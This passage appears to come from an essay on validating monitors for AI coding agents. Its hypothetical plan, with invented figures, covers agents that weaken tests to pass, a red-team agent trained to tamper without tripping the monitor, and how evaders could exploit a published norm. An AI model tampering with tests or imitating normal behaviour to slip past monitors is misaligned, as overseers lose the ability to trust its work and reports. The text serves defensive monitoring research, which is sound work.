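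6. Test against imitators. Cedar's answers looked so ordinary that the blue team recommended deploying it. People who know the norm should try to misbehave without disturbing it.

7. Set thresholds from base rates and costs. When misbehavior is rare, most flags may be wrong, which can be acceptable for choosing sessions to review but not for accusing anyone.

8. Follow a flag with a test whose result manipulation and innocence predict differently. The blue team suspected a harmless copy of its own reference model, and more residuals of the same kind might have repeated the mistake.

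### A plan for a fleet of coding agents

The numbers in this plan are invented. A company's coding agents complete 10,000 sessions a week, and the company worries that they sometimes weaken the tests used to judge their work. Its monitor counts edits to test files and compares the count with a prediction based on task type, programming language, size of the requested change and difficulty rating. Engineers record these before each session starts, so the agent can't influence them.

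To build the norm, engineers review 5,000 random sessions from May, at $20 each. They find tampering in 10, which suggests a base rate of 0.2 percent, or 20 sessions a week. They fit the norm on 3,000 of the clean sessions and use the other 1,990 to set a provisional threshold that flags 1 percent of them. The residuals are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 4 edits.

The engineers then review 300 sessions in which agents moved a project to a new testing framework. They find no tampering, but the monitor flags 24 of the sessions, or 8 percent, because this work requires many changes to tests. They add the type of task to the norm and run the monitor on 300 new sessions without tampering. It flags 4, or 1.3 percent, though the true rate could be as high as 3.4 percent.

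Next, to create known cases of tampering, they tell copies of the agent to weaken tests. The monitor catches 9 percent of sessions with 4 extra edits, 37 percent with 8, 75 percent with 12, and 95 percent with 16. It reaches 80 percent power at about 13 extra edits.

The company estimates that typical tampering adds 12 edits and that each missed case costs $1,000. It compares three thresholds:

| False-positive rate | False flags a week | Tampering sessions caught, of 20 | Weekly cost of reviews and missed cases |
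|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499 | 18 | $12,100 |
| 1% | 100 | 15 | $7,300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | $11,100 |

The company keeps the 1 percent threshold. About 13 percent of the flags will be right, which is enough to justify a $20 review.

A red team then trains an agent to tamper without making more edits than the norm predicts. The monitor flags only 3 of the agent's 100 sessions. In response, the company also starts reviewing 200 random sessions a week, regardless of their residuals. If agents tamper in 0.2 percent of sessions, ten weeks of these reviews have a 98 percent chance of including at least one session with tampering.

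In the first month, agents working on billing software average 3 more edits than predicted. They may be tampering, or billing tasks may require more changes to tests. Engineers run 200 of the tasks twice from the same starting point. In one run, the visible tests decide whether the work is acceptable. In the other, the instructions truthfully say that separate tests, which the agent can't see or edit, will decide.

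The excess falls from 3.0 edits to 0.6 when the visible tests no longer count, a drop of 2.4 with a standard error of 4√2/√200 = 0.4. Agents on another project, which had no excess, show a drop of only 0.2, so the new instructions alone don't explain the change. But a careful agent might also update visible tests more thoroughly when they count, so the engineers read the 50 sessions with the most extra edits. In 41 of them, the agent had removed or weakened a check that its code had failed.

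The company starts using hidden tests to decide outcomes in every project. Over the next ten weeks, its random reviews find no tampering in 2,000 sessions. If the tampering rate were still 0.2 percent, this would happen only about 2 percent of the time.

An auditor could make these claims from the results:

| Result | What the auditor could claim | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags 4 of 300 innocent framework sessions | Its false-positive rate on this work is probably below 3.4 percent | It is well specified for every kind of work |
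| It does not flag a session | It would probably have caught tampering with 13 or more extra edits | The session is clean |
| It flags a session | The chance of tampering is about 13 percent | The agent tampered |
| It flags 3 of 100 sessions by an imitator | It offers almost no protection against this kind of imitation | Agents in the fleet are imitating normal behavior |
| The billing excess falls when visible tests stop counting | Making those tests count caused most of the excess | Every extra edit was tampering |
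| Reviewers read 50 billing sessions and find 41 weakened checks | Agents tampered in those 41 sessions | The same share of all billing sessions involved tampering |
| Random reviews find no tampering in 2,000 sessions | With 95 percent confidence, the rate of tampering that reviewers can recognize is below 0.15 percent | Tampering has stopped |

### Objections

The most obvious objection is cost. The company spent $112,000 on 5,600 reviews before it could rely on the monitor. At the original rate of tampering, the monitor saves $12,700 a week, or $8,700 after paying for the random reviews, and recovers the $112,000 in about 13 weeks. A company with 100 sessions a week would save only about $127 a week and could not justify the same plan. It could use a monitor that someone else had validated on similar work, or do less validation and make weaker claims. Reporting the smallest detectable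 effect adds almost no expense once a developer has measured the spread.

Seeded cases may also be unrealistic. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, found many ways test environments can be contrived. An agent told to weaken tests may do it more clumsily than one that decides to on its own, and real misbehavior may happen mainly on tasks where it is hard to see. Developers should compare seeded cases with any confirmed real ones, and treat measured power as optimistic unless the two look alike. Even a crude test is useful when the monitor fails it, because a monitor that misses clumsy tampering is unlikely to catch careful tampering.

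Disclosure is a harder problem because evaders can use a published norm to learn what to imitate and a power curve to estimate how much they can get away with. The SEC keeps the variables in its accounting model secret for this reason. A developer could publish the error rates, the kinds of session tested and an approximate power curve, and show the exact variables and threshold only to an independent auditor. But these details may leak, or a system may infer the norm from which sessions the developer responds to, so the developer should still test the monitor against imitators that know everything about it. Random reviews are less vulnerable because an agent that knows the developer reviews 2 percent of sessions still doesn't know which ones.
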